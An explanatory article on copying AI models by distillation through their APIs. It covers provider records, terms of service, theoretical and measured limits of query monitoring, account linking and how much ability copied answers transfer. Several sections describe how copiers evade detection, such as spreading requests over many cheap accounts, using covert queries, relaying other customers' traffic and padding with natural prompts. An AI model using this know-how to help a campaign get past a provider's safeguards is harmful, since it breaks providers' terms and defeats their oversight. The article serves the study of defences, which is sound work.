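# Copying AI models through their APIs when the provider cannot tell who is asking

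## What a provider sees when someone uses its model

Providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to AI models that stay on the providers' own computers. Customers send text to a model and get text back, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets one firm's software send requests to another's. A customer who buys enough answers can use them to train a model of their own. Developers call this distillation, and the providers' terms forbid it where the new model would compete with theirs. The ban is hard to enforce because the provider usually cannot tell who is asking or how the answers will be used. The customer, in turn, cannot prove from an answer alone which model wrote it.

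### One request and the records it leaves

Suppose a small software firm wants its program to summarise legal contracts. The firm opens an account with a provider, enters a payment card and receives an API key, a long secret string that its software attaches to every request. When someone clicks "summarise", the software sends the provider the key, the name of the model, the text of the contract and an instruction. The provider's servers look up the key, check that the account is within its limits, and pass the text to the machines that hold the model. The model generates its answer one fragment of a word at a time. Automatic filters may scan the exchange for forbidden uses. The provider then returns the answer to the firm's software and charges the account based on the amount of text. The process takes seconds, and normally no employee of the provider reads any of the text.

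Providers can learn a fair amount from the traces that requests leave, though each kind of clue has a limit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, linked accounts by their network addresses, shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and metadata (the technical details that accompany a request), according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

| Record | What the provider has | What the record leaves open |
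|---|---|---|
| Account | The name, email address and organisation that the customer typed in | Who is using the key today |
| Payment | A card, or a company that pays invoices | Whose money it is |
| Network address | The last computer to forward the request | Where the user sits, if a relay stands in between |
| Prompt and answer | The full text, at least while the request is running | Why the customer wants the answer |
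| Volume and timing | Every request made with each key | Whether separate accounts belong to one organisation |
| After delivery | Nothing | Whether the answer goes into a memo or into training data |

The last row describes the biggest obstacle to enforcement. An answer is ordinary text and sends nothing back to the provider after it arrives. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026), a preprint that tests ways of protecting models, assumes in its experiments that the provider can alter an answer before sending it but cannot see what the recipient does with it.

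### Teacher and student

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version. In their smallest experiment, which used pictures of handwritten digits, a large network trained on 60,000 pictures made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network trained on its own made 146. When the researchers trained the smaller network again to also match the large network's outputs, it made 74.

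The gain comes from what an output contains. For each picture the teacher gives a probability for every digit, including the wrong ones. It might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. These numbers record which 2s look like 3s, which a bare label ("this is a 2") does not. They are also far too small to influence training, so Hinton and colleagues flattened them with a quantity called temperature, written T:

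$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here z is the teacher's raw score for a digit and q is the resulting probability. With T at 1, the formula gives the usual probabilities. With T at 20, the setting in this experiment, odds of a million to one shrink to about two to one, and odds of a billion to one to a little under three to one, which gives the student a signal it can learn from. In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training pictures. After they corrected the student's bias against the missing digit, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. The comparison of 146 errors with 74 slightly favours distillation, because the teacher's training included shifted pictures and other aids to generalisation that the small network trained on its own did not have. But the student gained much of that benefit without seeing any shifted pictures, which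 is what the experiment was meant to show.

A customer of a language model usually gets finished text without a probability for every word the model might have written, which makes distillation through an API cruder. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, says that distillation now commonly means prompting one model to generate training data for another. Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, also stresses that the practice is ordinary. Small models cost less to run and respond faster, so laboratories routinely distil their own largest models into lighter ones. Google makes its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models in this way. Academic researchers distil commercial models too, and the industry mostly considers that legitimate as long as it does not produce a commercial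 rival. When American companies and officials call distillation an "attack", they are referring to who is doing it and against whose wishes, but the training method is the same.

Copying from outputs also differs from stealing the model itself. A model consists of its parameters (or weights), which are the numbers set during training. For a leading model, the file that holds them is probably several terabytes. A thief who gets that file has the model's full abilities without needing the research team or months of training, and can modify it freely. Toner points out that distillation cannot deliver this. The copier still needs a base model, computing power and a training process, and the teacher's answers speed up or replace only some of the steps. The two acts also leave different evidence, because stealing the file requires breaking into a computer system or using an insider, while a distiller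 sends requests through the same API as every paying customer.

Concern that a paid interface can leak the model behind it predates chatbots. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied models hosted by Amazon and by BigML, a smaller machine-learning service, using between 650 and 4,013 queries each. The copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. The researchers had trained the target models in their own accounts, so the copying harmed nobody. The Amazon models were logistic regressions. A logistic regression with d inputs has d + 1 unknown numbers, and each reply that includes an exact probability supplies one linear equation, so d + 1 replies are normally enough to solve for them. The BigML models were decision trees, which sort an input by a series of questions and cannot be copied by solving equations. The researchers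 instead used the confidence value in each reply to recognise which path through the tree an input had taken, and varied the inputs until they had found the paths. Copying still worked when replies left out probabilities and confidence values, but it took up to a hundred times as many queries as equation-solving. A large language model has billions of parameters and returns text, so its copiers imitate its behaviour instead of solving for its parameters. In January 2025 OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this with its models, and politicians took up what had been a subject for security researchers. According to Mahmood's testimony to a US House committee, OpenAI repeated the accusation in a 2026 memo to that committee. The same year, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, and three US security agencies issued a joint warning, as Kobie (2026) reported in *What is AI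 distillation?*.

### Why providers hide the working

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Many providers hide this trace or show customers only a summary. The trace is useful to a copier because a student model trained on it can learn the method for reaching an answer as well as the answer itself.

Jiang measured how much a model's visible working helps someone copy it, by training one small open Qwen model on another's replies to 10,000 prompts. Trained on complete replies, the student solved 67.8% of a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Trained on only the final answers, it solved 31.4%. Its programming score did not fall, presumably because a finished program already shows most of the reasoning behind it. The experiment only approximates the commercial case, because the teacher's separate thinking mode was switched off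 and the working that Jiang removed was part of the visible reply. The student was also already a capable model, and some of the drop may have come from its learning to answer without working. Still, the mathematics result gives providers a commercial motive to withhold reasoning traces, though they may have other motives too. Anthropic's account of the Chinese campaigns reports that one laboratory, Moonshot, tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces, which suggests that rivals also value them. Hiding traces leaves ordinary customers with one less way to check an answer.

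### What the rules forbid

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit customers from using the service to train competing AI models, reselling it without approval, or helping anyone else do either. The May 2025 version of the OpenAI Services Agreement bars customers from using outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products, and from buying, selling or transferring API keys. Under both contracts, the customer owns the outputs, although Anthropic transfers its rights only if the customer complies with the terms. A customer can therefore own a text but have agreed not to train a competing model on it, and a court may or may not enforce that agreement.

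Often only the customer's purpose separates permitted use from forbidden use. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an undated and apparently older text, included an exception that let customers use outputs to train models that sort or classify data, provided they kept those models to themselves. A customer could therefore use the same ten thousand answers to train a private spam filter, which was allowed, or a competing chatbot, which was not, and OpenAI's logs would look the same in both cases. Anthropic's terms partly address this problem by requiring customers to cooperate when the company asks them to verify their identity and their use of the service, but the terms do not give Anthropic a way to check the replies.

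Regional bans apply in addition to the contracts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, for what it describes as national security reasons, and RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reports that OpenAI's products are unavailable there too. Some users in China get round such bans with a VPN, a service that relays traffic through a computer in another country, so that the provider records the relay's address. Companies have also got round them through subsidiaries incorporated abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extends the ban to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. One reason Anthropic gave was that such firms could use distillation to advance their own models. The wider rule is harder to apply because a request comes with a network address, which suggests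 a country, but does not show who owns the company sending it. Ownership is recorded in company registers, some of which are incomplete.

### Two gaps in knowledge

All of these rules depend on who the asker is, who owns them, and what they intend. The provider can judge this only from what the account holder says and from patterns in the traffic.

The customer also has little means of checking which model answered. A reply normally includes a model name, but the provider's own software fills it in, and the customer has no copy of the parameters to compare the reply with. Models also vary their answers to the same prompt, so one poor reply proves little, and a customer who suspects a weaker model needs many answers as evidence. In its 2025 agreement, OpenAI promises that its service will match its documentation in all material respects, and that it will give notice of any update that materially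 reduces what the service can do. Anthropic supplies its service "as is". In either case, the customer depends on the provider to report a change that the customer could not easily detect.

An intermediary makes both problems worse, even when it follows the rules. For example, a firm might sell a letter-writing assistant under its own brand without revealing whose model it uses. Each letter passes through the firm's servers, which add instructions and send the request on under the firm's API key. OpenAI's agreement expressly lets customers build applications on its API and offer them to the public. The person writing the letter sees the firm's brand, but the text might come from OpenAI, Anthropic or a free model on a rented computer, and the firm could change supplier without telling anyone. The provider sees one account, one payment method and one server address, with requests from perhaps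 thousands of people mixed together. If one of those people is saving the replies to train a model, the provider may have no way to tell that person's requests from the rest. OpenAI's contract makes the firm responsible for everything its users do through the application, but OpenAI still doesn't know who those users are.

Unauthorised resellers have the same structure and a stronger reason to withhold information from both sides. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

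## Why a query does not reveal its purpose

A provider that does not know who is asking can still read the question. Jiang assumes without proof that a copier's request is indistinguishable from a legitimate one. Cryptographers have proved something close to this for models far simpler than Claude or GPT. For language models, the assumption holds for only some copiers, and it holds much better for a single request than for a hundred thousand requests examined together.

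### Defences that only watch the queries

In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), the cryptographer Ari Karchmer studied what he called observational defences, which try to detect copying by analysing how a client's queries are distributed. Most published defences assume that a copier's queries will look unusual, according to *MISLEADER* (2025), which proposes a defence without that assumption.

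Karchmer calls a defence complete if benign clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches copiers and stops them from reconstructing the model. A defence can easily be complete by admitting everyone or sound by admitting nobody. His theorem concerns models that can be computed by a decision tree of polynomial size, which means the tree grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs. If a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient observational defence for these models can be sound while meeting even a basic form of completeness.

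The assumption concerns a puzzle called Learning Parity with Noise (LPN). Someone picks a secret string of n bits, k. The answer to any input string x is

$$f(x) = k_1x_1 + k_2x_2 + \dots + k_nx_n \pmod 2$$

except that a small random share of the answers comes back flipped. Without the flips, a little more than n random examples and ordinary algebra recover k. With them, nobody knows a fast method that works from random examples, and cryptographers assume that none exists. Karchmer needs the "subexponential" version, which extends the assumption to some attackers whose running time grows faster than any polynomial, though slower than an exponential.

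The puzzle becomes easy if the learner can choose the inputs. To find the third bit of k, the learner queries the string whose only 1 is in third place, repeats the query a few times and takes the majority answer. But anyone watching could recognize such queries and read off k too. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) gives algorithms that avoid both problems.

In a simplified version, a copier who wants the answer for input q picks a random string r, then asks about r and about q + r (added bit by bit). Each query looks random by itself, and if the model is a parity, the sum of the two answers is the answer for q. A watcher who added the two queries would recover q, so a real covert algorithm must also hide the relation between queries, which it does using LPN. Canetti and Karchmer's strict standard of privacy requires that someone who has only random examples of the model's behaviour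 be able to fake a record of the whole exchange that no efficient observer can tell from the real one. Their algorithms meet this standard for noisy parities and for polynomial-size decision trees.

The theorem then follows. A defence that admits a client whose queries are random examples must also admit the covert learner, because treating the two differently would be an efficient way of telling them apart, which LPN rules out. The copier does not need to know how the defence works or adjust later queries to earlier answers. Karchmer extended the technique to a wider range of input distributions in which the input variables are still independent, but only for functions that depend on very few of their inputs.

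The theorem does not carry over directly to language models. Nobody has shown that a chatbot falls within these classes, and its customers write sentences, in which the words depend on one another. The theorem rules out a guarantee against every possible copier, but a filter could still catch most actual copiers, since few are likely to bother with covert learning. The theorem also does not cover payment records or network addresses.

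Copying a language model is in one respect easier than the theorem supposes, because ordinary questions already make useful training data and there may be nothing to disguise. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar 2026, preprint) gives a bound for this case that needs no cryptography. Suppose that in a fraction π of weeks some innocent group of accounts behaves exactly as a copying campaign would, and that the provider tolerates false alarms in at most a fraction α of weeks. Then the chance of catching the campaign in a given week is at most α/π. For example, if a homework deadline produces the same pattern one week in ten and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, that chance is at most 10%.

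A campaign that differs slightly from ordinary use is a matter of patience. The best possible test needs on average about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

weeks to raise the alarm, where D is the average evidence that one week of campaign traffic adds. At α = 1% the numerator is about 4.6. A 45-day campaign lasts 6.4 weeks, so it is over before the average alarm if D is below about 0.72, that is, if a typical week's traffic less than doubles the odds that a campaign is under way.

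### One party behind many accounts

A provider acts against accounts, and a copier can open more of them. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, showed why this is hard to prevent. He was writing about peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers might hold backup copies of a file, and one machine posing as a hundred could end up with all of them. He distinguished entities, the parties that really exist, from identities, the names under which they appear. It is hard to establish that two identities belong to two entities if no trusted authority vouches for them.

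A system can test directly whether identities belong to different parties by setting each one a task that uses up some resource, such as a puzzle that takes computing time. A party with fifty times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can still pass as fifty members. The tests also have to run simultaneously, or one party can complete them for any number of identities in turn. Alternatively, accepted members can vouch for newcomers, but if q vouchers are enough for admission, q colluding members can admit as many invented identities as they like. Douceur concluded that doing without an authority would require nearly equal resources for everyone, simultaneous checks across the whole system, and more vouchers per newcomer than there are bad members. He thought no large system could meet these conditions.

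An AI provider is in a better position than a peer-to-peer network because it alone decides whom to admit, but it cannot independently tell which email addresses belong to the same person. It has to rely on records kept by others, such as card issuers or the bodies that allocate network addresses, and Douceur warned that systems that do this can fail when those records change. Fees are also a weak resource test. API customers pay by the amount of text, so a copier who splits ten thousand requests over a hundred accounts pays about the same as one who uses a single account. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* calls trusted certification the only approach that could remove the problem entirely, but adds that the certifying authority must make sure each party gets exactly one identity. Providers try to do this with identity checks, though Douceur offered no method for it.

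Spreading a campaign out also makes each account look dull. If a copier needs N exchanges from K accounts in T days, each account sends N/(KT) a day. Take a campaign of 28.8 million exchanges over about 25,000 accounts in 45 days, which lies between the smallest and largest that Anthropic has alleged:

$$\frac{28{,}800{,}000}{25{,}000 \times 45} \approx 26$$

An office worker with a chatbot open all day might send 26 messages. With 2,500 accounts the figure would be 256, and with 100,000 it would be between six and seven, so the copier can choose how busy to look as long as accounts are cheap. (These are averages, and a real campaign may load some accounts much more heavily than others.)

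Khilar cites two cases from a September 2026 report by Anthropic that differ widely in volume per account. In one, about 3,500 accounts carried more than 151 million exchanges in three months, or several hundred per account per day. In the other, a relay spread just under 300,000 customer requests over 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about six per account per day. A limit on volume per account would expose only the first. Khilar also mixed 50 copier accounts, each no busier than a typical user, into real chatbot conversations. Monitors that judge accounts one at a time caught the campaign in at most 1% of weeks.

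### Rare copiers and false alarms

Because copiers are a small minority of customers, even a good detector will mostly flag the wrong people. Here is an invented example. A provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to copiers, or one in 400. Its detector catches 90% of copiers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 22,500 copiers and 99,750 innocent accounts, and only about 18% of its flags are right. In general, if p is the share of copiers, c the share of them that the detector catches and f the share of innocent accounts that it flags, the share of correct flags is

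$$\frac{cp}{cp + f(1-p)}$$

Catching more copiers barely helps. A detector that caught all 25,000 would still be right only 20% of the time. What matters is f:

| Innocent accounts wrongly flagged | Number of innocent accounts | Copiers caught | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,750 | 22,500 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 9,975 | 22,500 | 69% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 22,500 | 96% |

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic claimed that its safeguards had a false-positive rate below 0.1% by its own measurement, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* applies the figure to a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Neither report specifies whether the rate refers to accounts or to requests. If it refers to accounts, the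 middle row of the table applies to the invented provider. If it refers to requests, an innocent customer who sends 20 a day for 45 days would send 900, and at a rate of 0.1% with independent errors, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.999⁹⁰⁰, or about 59%. One blocked request does much less harm than a closed account, and The Tribune reports that Anthropic aims its bans and usage caps at persistent abusers.

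### Linking accounts

A provider can identify copiers more reliably by judging accounts in groups. Suppose, in the same invented example, that 20 accounts share a payment card. If they belong to unrelated innocent customers, the detector flags 0.2 of them on average, and the chance that it flags five or more is little more than one in a million. If they belong to a copier, it flags about 18. With the same detector, a provider that acts only when five or more accounts are flagged would therefore almost never penalize a group of innocent customers or miss a copier.

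Prompts can link accounts, as cards can. In Anthropic's example, a prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Thousands of businesses could send something similar. Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The campaign of 151 million exchanges was also exposed this way, because all its accounts used one fixed prompt.

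Timing can link accounts even when the provider ignores what they ask. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, looked for traces of the software that decides which account sends the next request. Suppose eight copies of a program share forty accounts, and each copy waits for its answer before asking again. At most eight accounts are ever busy at once, and the total stays close to eight, whereas the number of busy accounts among forty strangers wanders up and down. Khilar measures this with a ratio:

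$$R = \frac{\text{variance of the total number of requests in progress}}{\text{sum of the variances for each account}}$$

R is 1 for independent accounts and less than 1 for accounts that take turns. The timing method ranked the rest of a campaign's accounts within 20 minutes when a fifth of them were already known. For several common ways of dividing the work, a random campaign account ranked above a random outsider at least 92% of the time. But the search failed when Khilar hid rotating groups of accounts in real commercial traffic and started with no known members. A legitimate company that spread its work over ten keys also looked exactly like a campaign, because timing can show that accounts share machinery but not what the machinery is for.

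The calculation with 20 accounts assumed that innocent accounts are independent, but linked accounts rarely are. Twenty accounts on one card probably belong to colleagues. If they run the same script and it triggers the detector, the detector will flag all of them at once. Khilar's query-monitoring study treats this as the main obstacle, because ordinary users coordinate too, and a campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most distinctive innocent group that week.

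That study's final test used 17 weeks of conversations held back from the design work. The best monitor caught campaigns built from a public set of maths problems every week, with false alarms in at most about 2% of weeks. When copiers padded half their traffic with natural prompts, it still caught them in 50 to 96% of weeks, depending on the setting. But in earlier tests, one monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks when an innocent group ran a standard maths benchmark from three or ten accounts, about as often as it did for real copying. Copiers made up 14 to 50% of the accounts in most of these tests. At 2.5% or below, Khilar found no monitor that was both sensitive and reliable, and copiers are 0.25% of the invented provider's customers.

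Mixing in other people's requests weakens the evidence further. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tests a detector that turns each query into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compares a window of 1,500 queries with past innocent traffic. The detector flagged every window made up entirely of copying queries, 93.7% of windows with 10% copying queries, and 59.0% of windows with 5%. It wrongly flagged only 0.3% of innocent windows, but those came from the same collections of text as the traffic used to set the threshold. When Khilar ran this kind of test on real traffic that changed from week to week, a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gave 11.6%.

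Mixing also makes groups of linked accounts harder to detect. If it cuts the invented detector's catch rate from 90% to 10% per account, the chance that at least five of the 20 linked accounts are flagged drops from near certainty to about 4%.

A copier without customers has to find or write prompts that pass for other people's, and in Khilar's tests, evading detection reduced the benefit of copying. A small student model gained 10.4 percentage points on school maths problems from 3,000 openly copied examples, but at most 4.4 from a campaign that evaded every monitor. That result rests on one very small model and one benchmark. A reseller does not have this problem, because its customers supply real prompts. If the relayed traffic has the same statistical pattern as other users' traffic, the α/π bound applies and no monitor that reads only queries can separate the two. Khilar did not simulate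 a relay, and a monitor might still detect one, for example if it interleaves several people's conversations in one account. Shared cards or timing might link the reseller's accounts, but closing them all would also cut off its ordinary customers.

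## How much ability can be copied from answers alone

A copier who gets past a provider's monitors can collect a large amount of text. The value of that text depends on how the copier uses it and on what the copier's own model could already do. Researchers can measure the effect of both in experiments where they choose the teacher model, the prompts and the student model.

The simplest method is imitation, in which the student trains to reproduce the teacher's answers, with or without the reasoning traces. A copier can also ask the teacher to grade or correct the student's attempts, or to write practice tasks. The grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

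### What imitation teaches

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, write the quantity that imitation tries to minimise as

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{|r_i|}\log P\left(r_i^{(t)} \mid q_i,\, r_i^{(<t)}\right)$$

Here q is a prompt, r is the teacher's reply, and P is the probability the student gives to the next token of that reply (a word or part of one), given all the preceding text. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this is the same calculation as ordinary fine-tuning. The copier sees only the token the teacher chose, not the likely alternatives that helped Hinton's student models.

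The sum that training minimises gives every token the same weight, whether it carries a decision or a turn of phrase. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, measured the effect on web agents, which are models that operate a browser. In one of their examples, an agent has bought one item in an online shop and needs to find the next. It clicks on the search box, and the teacher corrects this with one short command to return to the shop's front page, but also rewrites the agent's plan and notes in its own style. On a standard measure of how surprising a text is to the student, such corrections scored several times as high as the student's own text, and the reasoning in them up to ten times as high. The commands that fixed the mistakes made up only a few percent of the sum. A student can therefore spend most of its training on the teacher's wording.

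This may help explain why early attempts at copying were disappointing. Jiang recounts that Stanford's Alpaca project trained a small open model on 52,000 examples generated by GPT-3.5, and that Vicuna's developers used 70,000 shared ChatGPT conversations and claimed "90% of ChatGPT quality". In 2023 Gudibande and colleagues argued that such imitation copied ChatGPT's style more than its ability. Later work with reasoning traces showed that this conclusion does not hold in general. In 2025 both DeepSeek's R1 paper and a paper called s1 reported large gains in reasoning from training students on a teacher's traces. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) uses one of DeepSeek's students to teach a model with 3 billion parameters.

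A gap remains, though, between copying a teacher's style and copying its ability. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and rewarded the student for answers the second model classified as the teacher's. A student with 14 billion parameters became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on chat prompts, with GPT-4o scoring the answers. When Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a smaller student in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, its score on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rose only from 24.2% to 27.5%. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different teachers and students, and Hong and colleagues were promoting a rival method. Still, a method that rewards a student for resembling its teacher should do best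 on tests where that resemblance raises the score.

### When the student has little left to learn

Jiang's test of defences needed a copy made with no defence in place for comparison, and that copy was a poor one. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, answered 3,000 maths prompts, 3,000 programming prompts and 4,000 general prompts, once each. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was then trained on the answers in three passes.

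| Test | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 competition maths problems | 68.4% | 67.8% | 78.4% |
| 164 programming problems | 94.5% | 91.5% | 98.8% |
| Chat, scored from 1 to 10 by a model | 8.04 | 8.20 | 8.44 |

The teacher model scored ten points higher than the student in maths, and training the student on 10,000 of the teacher's answers did not narrow the gap. Only the student's chat score rose, and the judge for that score was the same Qwen model that the student had started from. Jiang attributes the weak result to the overlap between the teacher and the student, which come from the same model family.

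These figures also change the meaning of the student's maths score of 31.4% after training on final answers alone. Training on complete replies had taught it no maths, and training on bare answers had damaged a skill it already had. Jiang's tests of defences therefore measure harm to a student more than protection of the teacher's abilities.

Copying did help the very small model in Khilar's tests, which lacked the maths skill that the teacher's answers demonstrated.

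### Learning to work as a programmer

Developers now compete over the ability to do long jobs, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program. A coding agent does this by reading and editing files and running commands, and the full record of one job is called a trajectory. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen 3-32B on different numbers of trajectories from GLM-4.5-Air, a stronger open-weight model. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs.

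| Teacher trajectories | Faults repaired | Cost of data and training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | None |
| 400 | 33.5% | $37 |
| 1,500 | 38.9% | $138 |
| 4,200 | 41.8% | $386 |
| 7,400 | 44.0% | $679 |
| 16,000 | 46.6% | $1,469 |

The teacher repaired 50.5%, so training on 16,000 trajectories closed about 85% of the gap. The first 400 closed more than a third of it, while the last 8,600 added only 2.6 points. Part of the early gain probably came from learning the command format, because an agent that gets the format wrong fails however well it programs. Shen and colleagues fitted a curve to these results that levels off at about 70%, far above the teacher's score, but they call the extrapolation uncertain and expect a student's performance to be bounded largely by its teacher's.

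Ability is easier to copy when the target is narrow. Shen and colleagues drew all the trajectories from one codebase, the web framework Django. After training on 8,000 of them, the student scored 52.2% on Django's faults, against the teacher's 51.2%. The difference is within the noise, so this is a tie at best, but the student had about 32 billion parameters and the teacher 110 billion.

The correctness of the teacher's repairs made no measurable difference in sets of up to 7,400 trajectories. Shen and colleagues suggest that even a failed repair demonstrates useful skills, such as finding the right file. The reasoning traces mattered far more. With 4,200 trajectories, the student scored 41.0% with the traces and 23.0% with only the commands. The 23.0% comes from a single run, but it is slightly below the untrained student's score, so the commands alone seem to have taught nothing.

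This may be why teachers of similar ability differ in what they pass on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about as good at these repairs as GLM-4.5-Air, but training on about 4,800 of its trajectories brought the student to 30.0%, compared with 38.5% for a similar number from GLM. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to GLM's longer and more elaborate traces. Closed models can still be good teachers. About 5,300 trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4 brought the same student to 48.5%, although the agent's context window was twice as large in that test, which usually raises scores.

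A stronger teacher may do little to improve the student. GLM-4.6 repairs 60.8% of the faults, ten points more than GLM-4.5-Air, but students trained on 16,000 trajectories from each scored 47.1% and 46.6%. In *SWE-growth* (2026), a study of teacher-guided practice for coding agents, the student of the highest-scoring teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 31.1%, while a student taught by Qwen3.6 scored 31.7%. The student's size matters more. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters scored 31.7% with either GLM teacher, about 15 points below the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

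Ten months after SERA, He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-OPD*, started with Qwen3.5-9B, a model less than a third of the size of SERA's student that already repaired 57.9% of the faults in their set-up. They trained it on a larger model's attempts at 5,000 tasks and, like Shen and colleagues, kept the failed attempts. This time the student got worse, falling to 54.8%. He, Chen and colleagues think the teacher's way of working disrupted habits that already served the student well. They expect training only on successful attempts would recover part of the loss, but they did not test this.

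The same teacher did help when the student attempted each repair and the teacher supplied the probability it would have given to each token the student wrote. Training on these probabilities raised the score by 2.6 to 3.8 points, depending on the method. But a customer who receives only text cannot train a student this way, and Libon and colleagues note that many providers have restricted access to token probabilities because of the risk of copying.

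Restricting access to a model's token scores offers limited protection against copying. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026), Nie, Zhu and colleagues tried to copy a mathematical ability from a Qwen3 teacher model. Using the scores of only the most likely tokens transferred 12% of the ability, and using the full set of scores transferred 56%. Using text that the teacher generated transferred 96%.

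### Corrections, grades and tasks

A capable student model can get worse by imitating another model's habits, so a copier may do better to start from the student's own mistakes. Ishmam and Marino did this with text alone. They first trained a small web agent on a closed teacher's successful sessions, then had it try the tasks and collected its failures. For each failure, the teacher identified the earliest mistake and rewrote the session from that point, following samples of the student's style. Training then gave more weight to reasoning that made the corrected command more likely. The resulting agents scored 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points higher than agents trained by plain imitation and other standard methods.

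Hong and colleagues used the teacher as an examiner. For each maths problem, the student wrote eight attempts and the teacher wrote four answers of its own. The teacher compared the two sets and drew up between four and twelve marking criteria, each with a weight w. It then checked every attempt against every criterion, recording v as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the attempt passed:

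$$\text{reward} = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

One problem was to find when n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 is divisible by 2024. It never is, because the first three terms sum to n(n+1)(n+2), which is always even, and adding 1 makes the total odd. An attempt that factorised the expression but missed the argument about odd numbers earned 17 of 22 points, or 0.77. Another attempt made up a derivation and earned 5 points for stating an answer. A judge who gave each attempt one overall mark scored them 0.70 and 0.55, a narrower gap that gives a much weaker signal about which attempt to learn from.

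A Qwen student with 4 billion parameters rose from 24.2% to 65.0% on AIME 2024 when GPT-5.2 graded its answers through the API. With a single overall score instead of detailed criteria, the student reached 62.5%, so most of the gain did not depend on the criteria. Using an open teacher, Hong and colleagues could compare grading with imitation on the same problems. Imitating the teacher's answers added 2.5 points, and learning from its grades added 39.

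The student probably already had some of that ability. Its thinking mode was off in this test, and reinforcement learning may have taught it to reason at length again. The student taught by GPT-5.2 gained less than one point on a set of graduate-level science questions, which suggests that it learned little factual knowledge from its teacher. The main comparisons also lack a student trained on the same problems with a reward for correct answers and no teacher, so they cannot show how much of the improvement needed a teacher.

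Grading takes more requests than imitation. Each problem needs at least 13 requests (four for answers, one for a set of criteria and eight for gradings), so a single pass through the 17,000 problems Hong and colleagues used takes roughly 220,000. Libon and colleagues therefore count a copier's requests separately from its distinct prompts. Good prompts are hard to produce in bulk, and grading lets a copier learn more from each one.

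The teacher can also supply the tasks. In SERA, it received a randomly chosen function from one of 121 codebases and a vague complaint about it, and changed the code in response. It then described the change as a request a programmer might receive and carried out that request from scratch. The second attempt became training material. This produced tens of thousands of tasks without anyone having to collect real bugs. Shen and colleagues used the tasks for imitation, so their results do not show how useful a teacher's tasks are for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also requires a reliable way to check the student's work on each task, such as automatic tests.

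### What the answers cost

Jiang estimates that copying a model's abilities takes a few thousand queries and tens of dollars, but used an open model as the teacher and did not buy any answers. Jiang reports only the computing time used, about 15 hours on one graphics processor per experiment. The estimate is plausible for a small copy. Shen and colleagues give the price of Claude 3.7 Sonnet as $15 per million output tokens. At that price, even 10,000 replies of Jiang's maximum length would cost about $614.

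For a larger campaign, assume 13 million exchanges with replies of 2,000 tokens each, and a copier who pays the same $15 price without a discount:

$$13{,}000{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$390{,}000$$

Prompts cost extra. At $3 per million tokens, prompts of 500 tokens each would add about $20,000.

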